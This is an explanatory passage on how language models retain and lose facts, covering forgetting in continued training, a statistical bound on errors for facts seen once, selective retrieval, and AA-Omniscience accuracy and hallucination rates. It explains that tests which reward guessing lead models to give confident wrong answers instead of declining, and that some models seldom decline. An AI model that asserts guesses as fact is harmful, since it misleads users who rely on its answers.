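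The learning rate also differed. Chang and colleagues mostly kept to the original schedule, so their late checkpoint trained at a low rate. Kim and colleagues mainly used a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the 7-billion-parameter model's rate at Chang and colleagues' late checkpoint. If late checkpoints are more sensitive to large changes, the higher rate would harm them most.

Switching to medical abstracts is also a more abrupt change than continuing with the original mixture of text. But Kim and colleagues found the same trend with ordinary web pages and with other learning rates, so neither the type of text nor the learning rate is likely to explain it fully. The fine-tuning studies instead measure how well a model keeps its general abilities when it learns a new behaviour.

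For a developer, how much a model retains in the end matters more than how much it gains right after each exposure. Tracking the fictional facts step by step in Kim and colleagues' setting would show whether late checkpoints learn less from each exposure or just forget sooner.

### Confident errors about rare facts

Some wrong answers concern facts that the training text never stated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining makes a certain number of these errors unavoidable when facts follow no pattern. Birthdays are their main example, since nothing about a name reveals the date. The argument has three steps:

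1. **Estimate how much the text leaves out.** Suppose the text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only one about that person. By a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next such statement would be about someone whose birthday has not appeared is about 2,000/10,000, or 20%.
2. **Test whether the model can recognise true statements.** Half of the test statements are true and half are false, and the model accepts those to which it gives more than a set probability. For the 20% of cases that the text leaves out, it cannot tell the true date from the other 364. Whether it accepts all of these dates or rejects them all, it gets half of these cases wrong, which is 10% of the test.
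3. **Convert recognition errors into generation errors.** Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it generates statements is at least 2 × (its error rate on the test) − (the ratio of true to false statements) − δ.

The ratio in the last step is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's, and pretraining tends to make it small. The model must therefore get almost 20% of birthdays wrong, unless it declines to answer.

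This result uses the facts mentioned once only to estimate how many others are missing from the training text. It does not claim that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result by saying that the rate of invented facts roughly equals the probability of meeting a fact that the training text lacks. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once.

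Models make errors on facts that appear in their training text, and forgetting is one possible reason. A model that has forgotten a birthday that appeared three times in its training text may be no more likely to answer correctly than one that never encountered it. The statistical bound accounts only for facts missing from the text, so forgetting can push the error rate above it.

Models could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing is better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

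### Retrieval for rare subjects

Another solution is to search for a relevant document and add it to the prompt. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues proposed doing this only for subjects below a certain popularity, with a separate threshold for each relation. Their best system, which used a version of GPT-3, answered 46.5% of PopQA questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Searching selectively helped models with fewer than 10 billion parameters much less, because they needed documents for almost every question.

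Those models are long obsolete, but the reason to be selective still holds. Let a be the model's accuracy from memory, g the share of retrieved documents that lead to the right answer, and f the share of cases in which the model follows the document. If the model is equally likely to follow good and bad documents, its accuracy changes by:

f × (g − a)

Suppose a model answers questions about an obscure subject correctly 20% of the time from memory (a), the retrieved source is right 70% of the time (g), and the model follows the source 90% of the time (f). Retrieval then raises accuracy by 45 percentage points. For a famous subject with a = 95%, g = 90% and f = 50%, retrieval lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Retrieved sources have a larger effect, good or bad, on facts that are easier to override.

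Mousavi and colleagues compared retrieval with continued training. Their "less frequent" people and places still appeared in at least 1,000 training documents, so these are not rare subjects in the sense of PopQA. The table gives the recall scores:

| Model | Subjects | Before training | Best checkpoint | Document retrieved from all pages | Correct page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | frequent | 49% | 56% | 56% | 64% |
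| OLMo 7B | less frequent | 33% | 42% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | frequent | 60% | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | less frequent | 44% | 47% | 55% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | frequent | 38% | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | less frequent | 22% | 33% | 44% | 58% |

Retrieval from the full set of pages did better than the best checkpoint on less frequent subjects in all three models, but it did no better on frequent subjects in the two larger models. The comparison favors training because the researchers picked the best checkpoint after seeing the scores. It also favors the last column because they wrote the questions from the page they supplied.

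### What current models know without searching

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. In October 2026, the company replaced questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

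In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, compared with 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The three measures are related by:

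net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

This implies that Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of all questions incorrectly and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to fewer than 5% of questions. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives far more wrong answers because it seldom declines to answer.

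Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The questions have since changed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some developers have become much better at training models to decline to answer.

However, a low rate alone does not show that a model knows the answers. Artificial Analysis later recorded a rate of 1% on the original questions for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer most of them.

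### Comparing versions fact by fact

These scores don't show whether a new version has lost facts that users relied on. A developer can check by asking both versions the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 questions has risen from 70% to 73%, with 800 gains and 500 losses. Some of the losses will be noise. If the old version also had 300 losses between two neighbouring checkpoints, similar noise could explain more than half of the 500.

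Developers should also sort the losses by relation and by co-occurrence count. A cluster of losses in one relation, such as religion, may mean that the model's default answer has changed. If the lost facts are mostly rare ones, retrieval is a natural remedy. For frequent facts, it is worth checking whether the model will accept a correction in the prompt.

The same questions can help a developer decide when to stop continued training, as Mousavi and colleagues recommend. The developer should then measure the chosen checkpoint's recall on a separate set of questions, because the highest score among many checkpoints on one set will be partly due to luck.

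The training results may not fully apply to the largest models. Gottesman and colleagues' editing tests and the 100-epoch collapse come from 1-billion-parameter models. Overtraining appeared in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model but not in the 7-billion-parameter one, at least up to 3 trillion tokens, and Kim and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7 billion. Repeating these tests on a leading commercial model would require its intermediate checkpoints, which outsiders don't have. Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on model size, because a larger model still can't learn a birthday that its training text never mentions.
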